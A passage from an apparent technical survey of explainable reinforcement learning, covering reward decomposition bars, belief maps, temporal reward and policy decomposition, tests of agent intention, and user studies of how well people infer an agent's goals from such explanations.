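The pill bars are by far the longest because there are so many pills. But the agent turns left for the ghost, and would have done so even if it had meant giving up 19 pills. When only five pills remain, no pill bar can be longer than 5, although the agent still trades pills for ghosts at the same rate.

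That rate is the agent's priority, and each bar shows it multiplied by an expected quantity. MacGlashan and colleagues separate the two factors by giving each component a weight wᵢ, so that the total is Σ wᵢQᵢ(s, a). If the weights are 1 for pills and 20 for ghosts, a chart for turning left would show 90 for pills and 1 for ghosts before weighting, and 90 and 20 after. A user would learn more about the agent's priorities from the weights than from either pair of bars. The user could not predict a retrained agent's behaviour from the weights, however, because all the component values assume the current policy.

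The length of a bar also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes every bar ten times as long without changing which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

MacGlashan and colleagues also propose measuring a component's influence, meaning how much the agent's action would change without it. They work with continuous actions, such as the throttle of an engine. An exact measurement would mean finding a new optimal policy without the component, so they use an approximation:

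Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, λ is a step size, and ∇ₐ is the slope as the action changes slightly. Since Q − Q₋ᵢ is wᵢQᵢ, the formula measures how steeply one weighted component rises or falls around the chosen action. A component has low influence if its value is nearly the same for every action, even if that value is large. Adding a potential doesn't affect the slope, so it changes neither the influence nor the RDX.

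At a smooth peak of the total, the slopes of the components sum to zero. If there are only two components, their slopes are equal and opposite, so under the approximation both have exactly the same influence, however unequal their values.

### Merging and splitting components

The MSX for the robot that took the shortcut through the loading bay changes if the designers merge or split its reward components:

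| Division | Differences | MSX, positive part | MSX, negative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Delivery +6, punctuality +3, energy +1, collision −7, noise −1 | Delivery, punctuality | Collision |
| Delivery and punctuality merged as "service" | Service +9, energy +1, collision −7, noise −1 | Service | Collision |
| Delivery split equally between two parcels | Parcel one +3, parcel two +3, punctuality +3, energy +1, collision −7, noise −1 | Both parcels, punctuality | Collision |
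| Delivery and collision merged as "safe delivery" | Safe delivery −1, punctuality +3, energy +1, noise −1 | Punctuality | Noise |

In the last row, the largest gain and the largest loss have almost cancelled out. The explanation is now that the robot takes the shortcut to be punctual, despite some extra noise. It names noise because noise ties with safe delivery and comes first alphabetically. The shortcut still adds 7 points of expected collision penalty, but the user can't see this.

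Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the spacecraft simulation that reports separate rewards, combines the crash penalty and the equally large landing reward into one component. If we ignore discounting, a bar of 0 for that component could mean that the agent is equally likely to land or crash, or that it will do neither.

Merging also makes errors harder to find. When crashes have their own bar, a positive value must be an error, which a bar combining crashes and landings could hide. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their agent's crash values drifted above and below zero after it had learned to land. Capping the values at zero made the chart easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings. The separate landing bar revealed another fault. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent couldn't tell how long it had been waiting. When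 the researchers added a timer, the correlation between predicted and actual landing rewards over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to almost 1.

Very fine splits can instead hide a reward's effect on the robot's choice. Without its delivery component, robot A would dock, because going forward would be worth −5 and docking −1. If the designers split that component's 10 points into 5 for reaching the bed and 5 for handing over the parcel, removing just one half would leave going forward worth 0, which is still better than docking. Someone who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither half mattered.

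### Do the shaping terms in Lunar Lander have the potential form?

Researchers have divided essentially the same Lunar Lander reward in several ways. The Farama Foundation uses four components, with all the shaping in one of them. Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight, splitting the shaping into angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. MacGlashan and colleagues used nine, with a separate component for each leg.

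Juozapaitis and colleagues found that speed and distance dominated the MSX near the landing pad. With accurate values, this could not have happened if those rewards had exactly the potential form, because each shaping bar would equal the negative of its own potential, whichever action the agent took. All the shaping differences between actions would then be zero.

The simulation's code, *lunar_lander.py*, comes close to the potential form. It calculates a potential by subtracting 100 times the distance from the pad, 100 times the speed and 100 times the tilt, all in scaled units, and adding 10 for each leg on the ground. The shaping reward for each step is the new potential minus the old one. It departs from the exact form in two ways:

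- The code doesn't multiply the new potential by γ, although the agents of Juozapaitis and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99.
- On the last step, the code replaces the whole reward with −100 or +100. The agent therefore never pays back the potential it has built up, as it would if the final potential were 0.

In an episode of T steps, the shaping rewards then add up to

−Φ(s₀) + 0.01 × [Φ(s₁) + 0.99Φ(s₂) + … + 0.99^(T−3)Φ(s_(T−2))] + 0.99^(T−2)Φ(s_(T−1)).

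The first term is the same for every action, but the others depend on what happens later. The middle term builds up over many steps, despite its factor of 0.01. Suppose two actions both lead to a safe landing at rest, but one makes the lander fly 0.2 units slower for the next 50 steps. That adds 20 to the potential at each step, so that action's speed bar is longer by 0.01 × 20 × 39.5 = 7.9 points, where 39.5 is the sum of the discount factors. This difference equals the penalty for firing the main engine about 26 times, at 0.3 points per firing. The final term also puts part of the reward lost in a crash under "speed", because a lander that hits the ground fast ends with a low potential.

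These departures or estimation errors could explain why shaping appeared in the MSX. The code is newer than the 2019 experiments, and Juozapaitis and colleagues had slightly modified their simulator, so the last step may have worked differently in their version.

MacGlashan and colleagues got a similar result when they applied their influence measure to a different kind of agent. Over ten training runs, position, angle and speed kept a large influence until the end, which they read as "possible overreliance on shaping rewards". Under exact potential shaping, accurate values would have given all three an influence of zero. A direct test would be to correct the two departures from it and retrain the agent. Landing, crashing and fuel would then have to explain every choice, and any remaining shaping differences would be errors.

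### Components written by a language model

A language model can divide the reward so that designers don't have to do it by hand. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model rewrites a reward function's code to return several named parts instead of one number, and it chooses the names. The researchers tried this on a simulated set of water tanks. The reward there was easy to split because it was already a sum of three penalties, one for the error in each of two water levels and one for abrupt changes to the pumps.

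Kim and colleagues report that the system, in its best setting, matched questions to the right kind of explanation 97.5% of the time. They also measured how often it failed to write a requested control policy, but they report no test of whether the rewritten parts add up to the original reward. A second model checks generated code, but its instructions cover only control policies.

Anyone with both versions of the code could run them on recorded moves, including the ends of episodes, and compare the sums. The ends matter because the written description in *lunar_lander.py* calls the final ±100 an "additional" reward, but the code replaces the rest of that step's reward with it. A language model that followed the description would produce parts that added up correctly on every step except the last.

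Matching sums still wouldn't show that the labels are reasonable, because robot A's original chart and the manager's would both pass that test.

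## Does showing the expected future reveal what the agent intends?

No matter how the designers divide the reward, each bar still adds up rewards from different places and times. Several methods separate these. A belief map shows the places, temporal reward decomposition shows the times, and temporal policy decomposition gives the probability of chosen events at each future step. Saulières counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcomes, fewer than for any other way of explaining an action.

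### How an agent learns a belief map

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau and colleagues proved that Q-values alone can't always show which future an agent expects, so they record the expected future while the agent is learning. Alongside its Q-values, the agent keeps a second table, H. For each state s and action a, H(s, a) contains one number for every state-action pair the agent might reach later. That number is how often the agent expects to visit that state and take that action, with later visits discounted.

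Whenever the agent corrects a Q-value, it also corrects the matching map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The term 1(s, a) is a map that is 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The rule is the Q-learning update with this map in place of the reward, so it counts visits instead of rewards.

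Suppose robot A is still learning, with α = ½, γ = 1 and both tables starting at 0. Its last move, from the north corridor into the ward, earns 10 − 1 = 9. After the robot makes this move once, the move's Q-value is 4.5 and its map shows half a visit to that move. Next time, the robot updates both tables for the move from the fork into the corridor, which earns −1 if there is no collision. The new Q-value is ½ × (−1 + 4.5) = 1.75. The new map shows half a visit to this move and a quarter of a visit to the last one. Multiplying those visits by their rewards gives ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 9, which is also 1.75.

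Yau and colleagues prove that this always works. If both tables start at zero, then after every update

Σ H(s, a; x, b) R(x, b) = Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over all later states x and actions b. The proof is by induction. Zero visits multiplied by any reward give zero, so the two sides agree at the start. Each update then moves both sides the same fraction of the way towards matching targets, so they still agree afterwards.

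Starting both sides at zero is the easiest way to make them match, but any other matching start would also work. If the Q-value of robot A's last move started at 5 and its map at zero, the two sides would differ by 5 at first, by 2.5 after one update and by 1.25 after two.

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees that the map matches the Q-value, but both can be wrong. In the example, both tables are only partly trained, so the map shows a quarter of a visit for a move that the robot will certainly make.

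Many different maps also match the same Q-value, as with the robot that earns 10 at either ward. Yau and colleagues checked their programs by multiplying the maps by the rewards and comparing the results with the Q-values, but this check would miss a map with the wards swapped. When the maps and Q-values are stored in tables, the update rule prevents this mistake because it updates both using the same best action.

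The guarantee does not extend to neural networks. The proof requires initial predictions of zero, but a network starts with random weights, so its first predictions aren't zero. The proof also requires each update to change one entry of each table by the same fraction. Training a network on one state changes its predictions for many others, and the Q-values and the map come from separate networks. Yau and colleagues still expect the map to become a good approximation, but acknowledge that it could misrepresent what the agent intends.

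The theorem also assumes that a given action in a given state always earns the same reward. Blackjack violates this assumption, because a player who stops drawing cards may win or lose. The researchers solved this by adding separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing, each with a fixed reward. Someone could treat collisions in the hospital the same way. The map would then show 0.1 expected collisions for a 10% risk and 1 for a certain scrape, while the collision bar would be the same for both if each had an average penalty of 2 points.

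### Blackjack, a balanced pole and a taxi

An agent trained for 500,000 episodes on a simplified blackjack game. When it held 10 and the dealer showed 7, the map for drawing a card showed that the agent expected to keep drawing until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20 because every face card counts as 10.

A second agent learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games and stopped drawing too early. Its map showed that it did so because it overestimated its risk of going bust. Simulating this agent's games would not have revealed the error, because the simulated cards would have been drawn with their true probabilities. A developer looking for faults wants to see such mistaken expectations, but the cleaner wants to know where the robot will actually go, and a map can be wrong about that if the training was poor or the building has changed.

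The next test was cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues grouped the positions and speeds into 162 states. From a given starting point, the simulation always followed the same path, but the map spread over many states. They attribute the spread to the grouping, which gives the agent only its approximate position and speed.

In Taxi, the map at first overlaid several routes, including the way to the passenger and the way to the destination, then narrowed to a single shortest path as the trip went on. The map was therefore clearest late in the trip, when a bystander would have the least time to act on it. It also adds up all future visits, so it doesn't directly show their order.

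Subtracting one action's map from another's shows how the two futures differ. In Taxi, this comparison revealed the two equally good policies. In another state, it showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck in place. The maps from neural networks were similar but fuzzier.

### The three robots on a belief map

With exact values, the maps for going forward from the junction would be as follows, if we add up the entries for each place and count arriving at a ward as a visit:

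| Place | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| North corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| South corridor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Porter's lodge | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| North ward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| South ward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cleaner can now see that only robot A will use the wet corridor. Robot C is going to the same ward, but by way of the lodge. If the state records what a robot is carrying, the map also shows that robot C will have a keycard when it leaves the lodge, but not why it needs one.

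Each bar in the reward chart is visits multiplied by rewards, so the map can also be used to produce the chart. Yau and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary.

The main obstacle is the size of the table. In a building with 1,000 locations and four actions, the robot has 4,000 Q-values, each with a map of 4,000 numbers, for a total of 16 million numbers. Adding ten battery levels and whether the robot has a parcel multiplies the number of states by 20 and the size of the table by 400, to 6.4 billion. Yau and colleagues say their method is best suited to small problems. They suggest mapping human concepts instead of states, so that an explanation of a chess move could mention a knight that will later be pinned, but someone would have to choose the concepts.

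### When does each reward arrive?

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers and colleagues replace the Q-value with a list. It contains the expected reward at each of the next N steps and one last number for everything later. In their example, a drone can fly towards four coins worth 1 point each or a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lists are:

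- Coins: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, which add up to 3.52.
- Treasure: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26.

Both routes offer 4 points, and the drone prefers the coins because most of them come sooner.

The agent learns the list by shifting it. At the fork, robot A's list for its best action is (−3, 9, 0), where −3 is the energy cost of one move plus the average collision penalty. The robot earns −1 for moving from the junction to the fork, so the training target for that move puts −1 at the front and pushes the fork's entries back, giving (−1, −3, 9). With discounting, γ multiplies the shifted entries, and any entry pushed past the end is added to the last one. Each entry needs its own training signal. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum, the entries did not converge to the right values, which is expected because many lists have the same sum.

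Robots B and C have the same list as robot A. The list can distinguish ten letters from one large delivery, but it doesn't show the cleaner which corridor a robot will use.

Towers and colleagues tested the method on agents that had already learned to play three Atari video games. For each, they trained a new "student" network, first on a million steps of the original agent's experience and then on 4 million steps of its own play. With lists of 25 rewards, the students scored slightly higher than the originals:

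| Game | Original agent | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from one training run per game, and the students had extra training, so the scores suggest that the longer output does little harm but are weak evidence that it helps. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274. A student is also a new agent that may break ties differently from the original, so the owner of a working robot would have to replace it with the student to be sure that the list described the robot in use.

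In Space Invaders, the student predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. It predicted the timing of the next two rewards precisely, but spread later ones over several steps. Training clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so Towers and colleagues read each entry in its list of predicted rewards as the probability of a reward. But clipping turns rewards of 10 and 200 both into 1, so these lists can't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

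The most informative comparison came from Seaquest, a submarine game. Firing had an early advantage over doing nothing, then a disadvantage a little later, and after that the difference disappeared. The researchers inferred that if the agent didn't fire now, it would probably fire soon afterwards. An ordinary RDX would add the early gain to the later loss and show a small advantage for firing, without showing that doing nothing probably just delayed the shot.

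Heat maps gave some information about location. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for predicting the next step's reward, and the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away. A similar heat map for robot A's third move might highlight the north ward. That would show that the north ward's part of the image affected the prediction, which is only indirect evidence that the robot will drive there.

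### The probability of an event at each step

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* lets the user choose which outcome to predict for each future step. The outcome can be a reward, a reward component or an event such as entering the north corridor. Ruggeri and colleagues call each prediction an expected future outcome. For an event, the prediction is the probability that it will happen at that step.

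The method uses fixed-horizon temporal difference learning, which means learning a separate total for each number of steps ahead. Let G_h(s, a) be the expected discounted total of the outcome over the next h moves, with G₀ = 0. After a move from s to s′ with outcome o, the estimate of G_h(s, a) shifts towards

o + γG_(h−1)(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent's policy would pick in s′. Subtraction then gives the expected outcome at move h:

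(G_h − G_(h−1)) / γ^(h−1).

For robot A and the event "enters the north corridor", G₁ is 0 and G₂ is 1, so the event happens at the second move. For robot B, both values are 0.

Each total depends only on the one for the next shorter horizon, so errors in an estimate can't feed back into it. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that estimates stored in tables converge if the data keep covering every state and action. The data can come from an agent that explores, while a′ comes from the policy that the user wants explained. Users can therefore predict what would follow an action the agent would normally reject, and explain an agent that has already finished training.

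The method can also split each reward component by time. For all three hospital robots, this gives −1 for energy on every move, −2 for collision on the second and +10 for delivery on the third. To tell robots A and B apart, someone has to add the corridors to the list of events. Robot C would then show a probability of 0 for both corridors, followed by a delivery, which would be puzzling unless someone had also listed the lodge.

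Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method in a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of leaving the taxi where it is. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger at steps 4–5 and drop them off at steps 9–10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first, and the pickup would come at step 18 or later. The user can see what the taxi will do next, as they could with a displayed subgoal, but without anyone having to build a second controller to choose subgoals.

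The researchers conclude that the explanations are "reliable and trustworthy". The average errors support this better than the largest errors do. The mean squared errors were all below 0.001, but the largest error in a probability, averaged over ten runs, was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the taxi would take, depending on the event. For the other actions, it was between about 0.2 and 0.78. A user comparing a chosen action with a rejected one could therefore occasionally be badly misled. Most errors were underestimates, so the researchers labelled the leftover probability "terminated/unknown".

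### Running the agent in a simulator

TalkToAgent, the system in which a language model rewrites the reward function as named parts, also splits the Q-value by time. Kim and colleagues write it as

Q(s, a) = E[Σ_k Σ_t γᵗ r_(t,k)],

where r_(t,k) is the reward of type k at step t. The system doesn't learn these amounts. It runs the trained agent in a simulator and records them.

This requires no retraining, and it avoids one problem with actor-critic agents because the rewards follow from actions the actor picks, not from the critic's estimates. It relies on a simulator, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may not be available outside the laboratory. Their approach builds on an earlier method that simulates the single most probable future. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise that method for leaving out other possible outcomes.

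The water-tank experiment shows how easily a forecast can turn into a claim about priorities. The explanation generated from the simulated rewards was that the controller first concentrated on the water level in the second tank and later reduced the errors in both tanks. Kim and colleagues describe this as showing how the agent "prioritized rewards over time". But the reward function weights the two errors equally. Pumps and pipes connect the tanks, so the plumbing may have determined which error fell first.

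At one point, the first tank's level moved away from its target before moving towards it. When the researchers had the system simulate the opposite control behaviour, the first tank's wrong-way movement shrank, but the second tank's grew, and control became worse overall. This comparison suggests that the first tank's wrong-way movement was a trade-off for controlling both tanks well, which nobody could have learned from the original forecast alone.

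### Pictures of a different past, and intentions from behaviour

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how each action will change their surroundings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) added a second network that works backwards, trained on the same recordings in reverse order. When a user expected a different action, this second network generates a picture of the scene that should have come before that action. If a user asked why robot C didn't go straight to the side door, a good picture would show the robot already holding a keycard.

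In a test of the pictures, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a game because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Those who saw the pictures correctly identified the change 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. The participants were looking for the cause of a failure, which is easier to check than a goal. The reverse network also learns what tended to precede an action in the recordings. Someone would have to put the agent in the pictured scene to confirm that it would take the action there.

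One can also ignore the agent's values and watch what it does. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a method that starts with a list of desires the agent might have, such as delivering to the north ward. The method then estimates, from many observations, how often the agent takes each action in each state and where that action leads. The agent's "intention" to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so from its current state, and an action has a purpose if it raises that probability. If a robot turns north at the fork 60% of the time and then always delivers, its intention to deliver there is 0.6 at the fork and 1 after it turns north.

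*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) reports applying the method to recordings of real driving and points out a weakness in the measure, which mixes how much the agent tries to do something with how feasible it is. An intention of 0.5 could belong to a robot that always tries to reach the ward but finds the lift broken half the time, or to one that tries only half the time and always succeeds. In unfinished work, Montese compares the intention with the highest value it could have if the agent chose every action to fulfil that desire. The robot with the unreliable lift would score 0.5 out of 0.5, and the other 0.5 out of 1. She also plans to study how several intentions interact, such as changing lanes while staying safe.

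The methods have different requirements, which often decide whether someone can use them on a particular robot:

| Method | Separates robots A and B? | Shows robot C's keycard? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Yes | Yes, if the state records it | Learning the map during training; a small state space |
| Temporal reward decomposition | No | No | Retraining the agent |
| Temporal policy decomposition | If someone lists the places | If someone lists it | New experience in the environment; a list of outcomes |
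| Simulated future | Yes | Yes, if the simulator includes it | An accurate simulator; many runs if chance matters |
| Policy graph | Yes | If the observations record it | Many observations; a list of possible desires |

### Why a predicted outcome is not an aim

A belief map contains everything the agent expects to pass through, whether or not it matters to the agent's choice. Yau and colleagues nevertheless call the map's contents the agent's "intended outcome", and users will probably read them that way too. The paper cites the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions.

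Robot D also delivers to the north ward through the porter's lodge. It can open the side door without a keycard and goes through the lodge only because the corridor is closed. The porter hands a keycard to every robot that passes. Robots C and D therefore have identical maps, including the visit to the lodge and the keycard, even though the keycard is a means to the delivery for robot C and a side effect for robot D.

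Sometimes the rewards make it obvious whether an agent intends an outcome. In one state of the fuel experiment, Ruggeri and colleagues found that the taxi preferred to go south even though this gave it about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Nobody would conclude that it intended to run out, because doing so carries a 100-point penalty. But neither the keycard nor a footprint on a wet floor has a reward, so the reward function provides no such clue.

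Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests of intention that compare an agent's choice with what it would do if things were different. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts one of these tests. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action at least as good as the chosen one, provided the guarantee includes nothing unnecessary. For robot A, going forward is worth 5 and docking is worth −1. If the delivery would happen even if the robot docked, docking would be worth −1 + 10 = 9, so the robot intends the delivery. If the footprints would appear even if it docked, docking would still be worth −1, so the robot does not intend the footprints.

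This test can miss a means to an end. If docking is robot C's only alternative, guaranteeing the delivery is enough to make docking better, so the keycard doesn't need to be guaranteed too and doesn't count as intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a definition that counts outcomes that help the agent reach its final goal, but still excludes accidental side effects.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) describes a test that removes an outcome instead of guaranteeing it. In its example, someone plans to destroy a plane for the insurance money, which will kill the passengers. If there were no payout, the best plan would be to go shopping, so the payout is intended. If the passengers could not die, the best plan would stay the same, so their deaths are not intended. The same test distinguishes robot C from robot D. Without a keycard, robot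 C would dock, while robot D would still make its delivery.

But the law doesn't always excuse people for side effects. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that a result can count as intended, even if the person didn't want it, if they foresaw it and it was extremely likely to follow from something they did intend. By this standard, robot A's footprints might count as intended, but only if its state records wet floors. Otherwise neither its values nor its belief map can represent the footprints.

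Montese's proposed correction doesn't solve the problem either. Robot A is certain to cross the wet floor, and trying to cross it would not make that any more likely, so it scores 1 out of 1 for crossing. It gets the same score for making the delivery.

The removal test is harder to apply to a trained agent than on paper, because it depends on what the best plan would be after the change, and a trained agent may keep following its old plan. Singh and colleagues trained their agents in kitchens where nothing ever moved, so that the agents would fail when something changed. If robot C had always found a keycard at the lodge, it might still drive there after the porter had run out. Someone watching could wrongly conclude that the keycard didn't matter to it. A fair test needs an agent that has learned what to do when keycards are missing, or one that can work out a new plan.

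Yau and colleagues write that their proofs rule out wrongly attributed intentions for agents that use tables. The theorem ensures that the map matches the Q-values, but robots C and D could both have perfect tables and still visit the lodge for different reasons. The cleaner may not care about the reason, because the map already shows which robots will pass. It would matter to a porter thinking of moving the keycards to another room, because robot C would have to go there instead, while robot D would keep coming to the lodge.

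## How well do people judge an agent's goal from such explanations?

Porters and cleaners who look at a chart form an impression of the robot's goal without applying formal tests of intention. It takes experiments to find out how often that impression is right. In experiments so far, people who saw reward bars usually understood the agent better than people who didn't, but they still made many mistakes, and their confidence did not reliably predict their accuracy.

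### A tank that has to choose a target

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank sat in the middle of a map and had to attack an object in one of the four quarters. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damaging friends. It learned six component values, including one for destroying enemy forts and one for damaging friendly forts.

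The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw reward bars for every action, one saw saliency maps (images that highlight the objects with the most influence on the agent's values), one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions.

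*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, lists the four facts that earned participants a full score: the agent acted consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies rather than friends, and preferred large, healthy targets. Participants who saw the bars, with or without the maps, scored significantly higher than the rest (p = 0.012). The effect was modest. Going by the published test statistic, seeing the bars accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. Only the bars and maps together produced a significant improvement over no explanation.

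The first two facts are true of almost any agent that has finished learning Q-values, so the score partly measured general knowledge of how such agents work. The bars seemed to teach this, since 36 of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was maximising its score had seen the bars.

The bars also helped a few people notice that the agent often predicted large penalties for damaging friends when it was about to attack an enemy. This was odd because, after training, it appeared never to attack a friend if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced this "paranoia" to drSARSA, the training rule whose values include the agent's random exploration. Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen the bars. One wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen". This describes the values behind the agent's choices fairly, but it could easily lead someone to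 wrongly expect the agent to attack its friends.

Participants who saw the bars were also better at predicting the agent's choice on the three maps that had an enemy tank and a nontrivial decision. Many people expected the agent to attack the tank because it was weak or threatened a friendly city. But none of the six reward components was for damaging tanks, and the agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy. Participants could have learned this from the bars' labels alone.

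At other turns, the bars didn't reliably help. At one turn, everyone who had seen only the bars made the wrong prediction, and at three turns the people who had seen both explanations did worst while those who had seen neither did best. Participants made each prediction before they saw the chart for that turn, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier charts, and their accuracy didn't appear to improve over the session. People who saw the bars also reported a higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.54).

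The agent's subgoal was easy to identify in the game because each action was an attack on a visible object. Anyone who knew the action also knew the target.

### Which reward matters more to the agent?

Septon and colleagues asked participants directly which reward component in each pair the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. In their Highway study, agents drove on a simulated multi-lane road and earned rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. An agent called Fast and Furious earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right, and three other agents had different rewards. Their Pacman study used three agents that favoured normal pills, power pills or the ghosts that Pacman can eat after a power pill.

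Some participants saw reward bars and others did not. In half of the conditions, participants saw important states, where the agent's choice made a large difference to its expected reward. In the other half, they saw a random sample of states from the agent's play. After screening, 127 people remained in the Highway study and 159 in the Pacman study.

The bars improved accuracy in both studies, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway and below 0.001 in Pacman when the selection of states was the same. Choosing important states helped on average only in Pacman. Two difficult comparisons illustrate the size of the effects. In one, the agent Fast and Furious valued speed slightly more than lane changes, and in the other, an agent valued ghosts slightly more than normal pills.

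| What participants saw | Speed over lane changes, correct | Ghosts over pills, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled states, no bars | 18% | 12% |
| Important states, no bars | 26% | 30% |
| Sampled states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important states with bars | 55% | 31% |

In the highway task, the reward bars raised participants' accuracy by 26 to 29 percentage points. In the ghost comparison, they raised it by 8 points or 1 point, and participants who saw the bars still did no better than chance.

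Participants without bars watched short videos, while participants with bars looked at still images, so the two groups differed in more than the bars. The participants with bars did better despite seeing less of the agent's behaviour. But they also saw several charts for each agent, eight in Highway and five in Pacman, which is a much better basis for judging priorities than one chart. The Highway charts had bars for the three positive rewards but none for the 3-point crash penalty, so participants could not have compared how much an agent valued speed with how much it valued safety.

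Septon and colleagues trained all their agents with HRA, whose bars can poorly predict what an agent will do. This matters less for a question about the agent's priorities than it would for one about where the agent will go.

### What counted as a correct answer in Pacman?

To score the answers, the researchers needed to know each agent's true priorities. For the highway agents, they could use the sizes of the rewards. This didn't work in Pacman, because normal pills vastly outnumber everything else in the maze. They instead watched several full games and judged each agent's preferences from its actions and Q-values.

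For the agent that favoured normal pills, the resulting order was the exact reverse of the rewards per item:

| Item | Reward for eating one | Priority in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pill | 1 | Highest |
| Power pill | 5 | Middle |
| Blue ghost | 20 to 160 | Lowest |

This agent's highest priority is ghosts, judged by its trade-offs. The answer key instead reflects how much each source contributes to the agent's expected total reward and how the agent spends its time. One participant wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills", which was correct by the key but would be wrong as a description of the agent's trade-offs.

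The answer key also gave people with bars an advantage, because they saw component values for the agent's chosen action, the same kind of values that determined the right answers. The Pacman study is therefore good evidence that people can read which bars are long. The Highway study is better evidence that they can infer priorities, although its effects were less certain.

### Bars alongside contrasting outcomes

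A chart compares the agent's chosen action with its alternatives in points, and a video can show what each of them leads to. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined the two in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. At a chosen moment, they forced the agent to take its second-best action, then let it follow its own policy for seven more steps. The video showed this alternative next to what the agent actually did.

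The researchers used three of the reward functions from the Highway study, again with HRA, and showed four situations per agent. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw all three types that explain single decisions.

| Explanation | Study 1, correct | Study 1, confidence out of 5 | Study 2, correct | Study 2, confidence out of 5 |
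|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | not reported | not tested | not tested |
| Reward bars | 45% | 3.80 | 48% | 4.02 |
| Contrasting outcomes | 42% | 4.04 | 40% | 3.93 |
| Bars and outcomes | 64% | 4.03 | 63% | 3.83 |

The combination was clearly better than the bars alone. The first study's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen participant who saw the combination would outscore one who saw only the bars about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Practice may have contributed to the result in the second study, where participants always saw the combination last, but practice can't explain the result in the first.

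Amitai and colleagues describe the scores for single explanations as better than random. That can only be right if participants had more than two answers to choose from, as in the earlier studies, because guessing between two components would average 50%.

The benefit was largest for an agent whose two most valuable rewards were for changing lanes and for driving in the right-hand lane. Both rewards can lead an agent to move right, so a video of a car moving right doesn't show which reward the agent was pursuing. The bars help people tell which it was, while the video shows what the agent does next. HRA's bars are weak forecasts, which may be another reason the videos added so much.

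The choice of states mattered too. When the researchers sampled states by how often the agent encountered them, participants who didn't have both explanations did worse than a coin toss on the less informative states. A user who needs an explanation of one particular decision can't choose a more informative state instead.

Better scores on questions about strategy don't guarantee better decisions. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports a study in which altered images of a game helped people understand which strategies different agents pursued, but didn't help them pick a suitable agent for a particular task.

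### Which reward function is this agent maximising?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, came closest to asking people for a goal on the basis of one explanation of one decision. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different reward functions:

- One agent earned a point for every dot it ate.
- One earned a point for every energy pill and every ghost.
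- One earned half a point for every step it survived.
- One lost half a point for every step it survived, so it tried to die quickly.

Each of 100 participants answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. In each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

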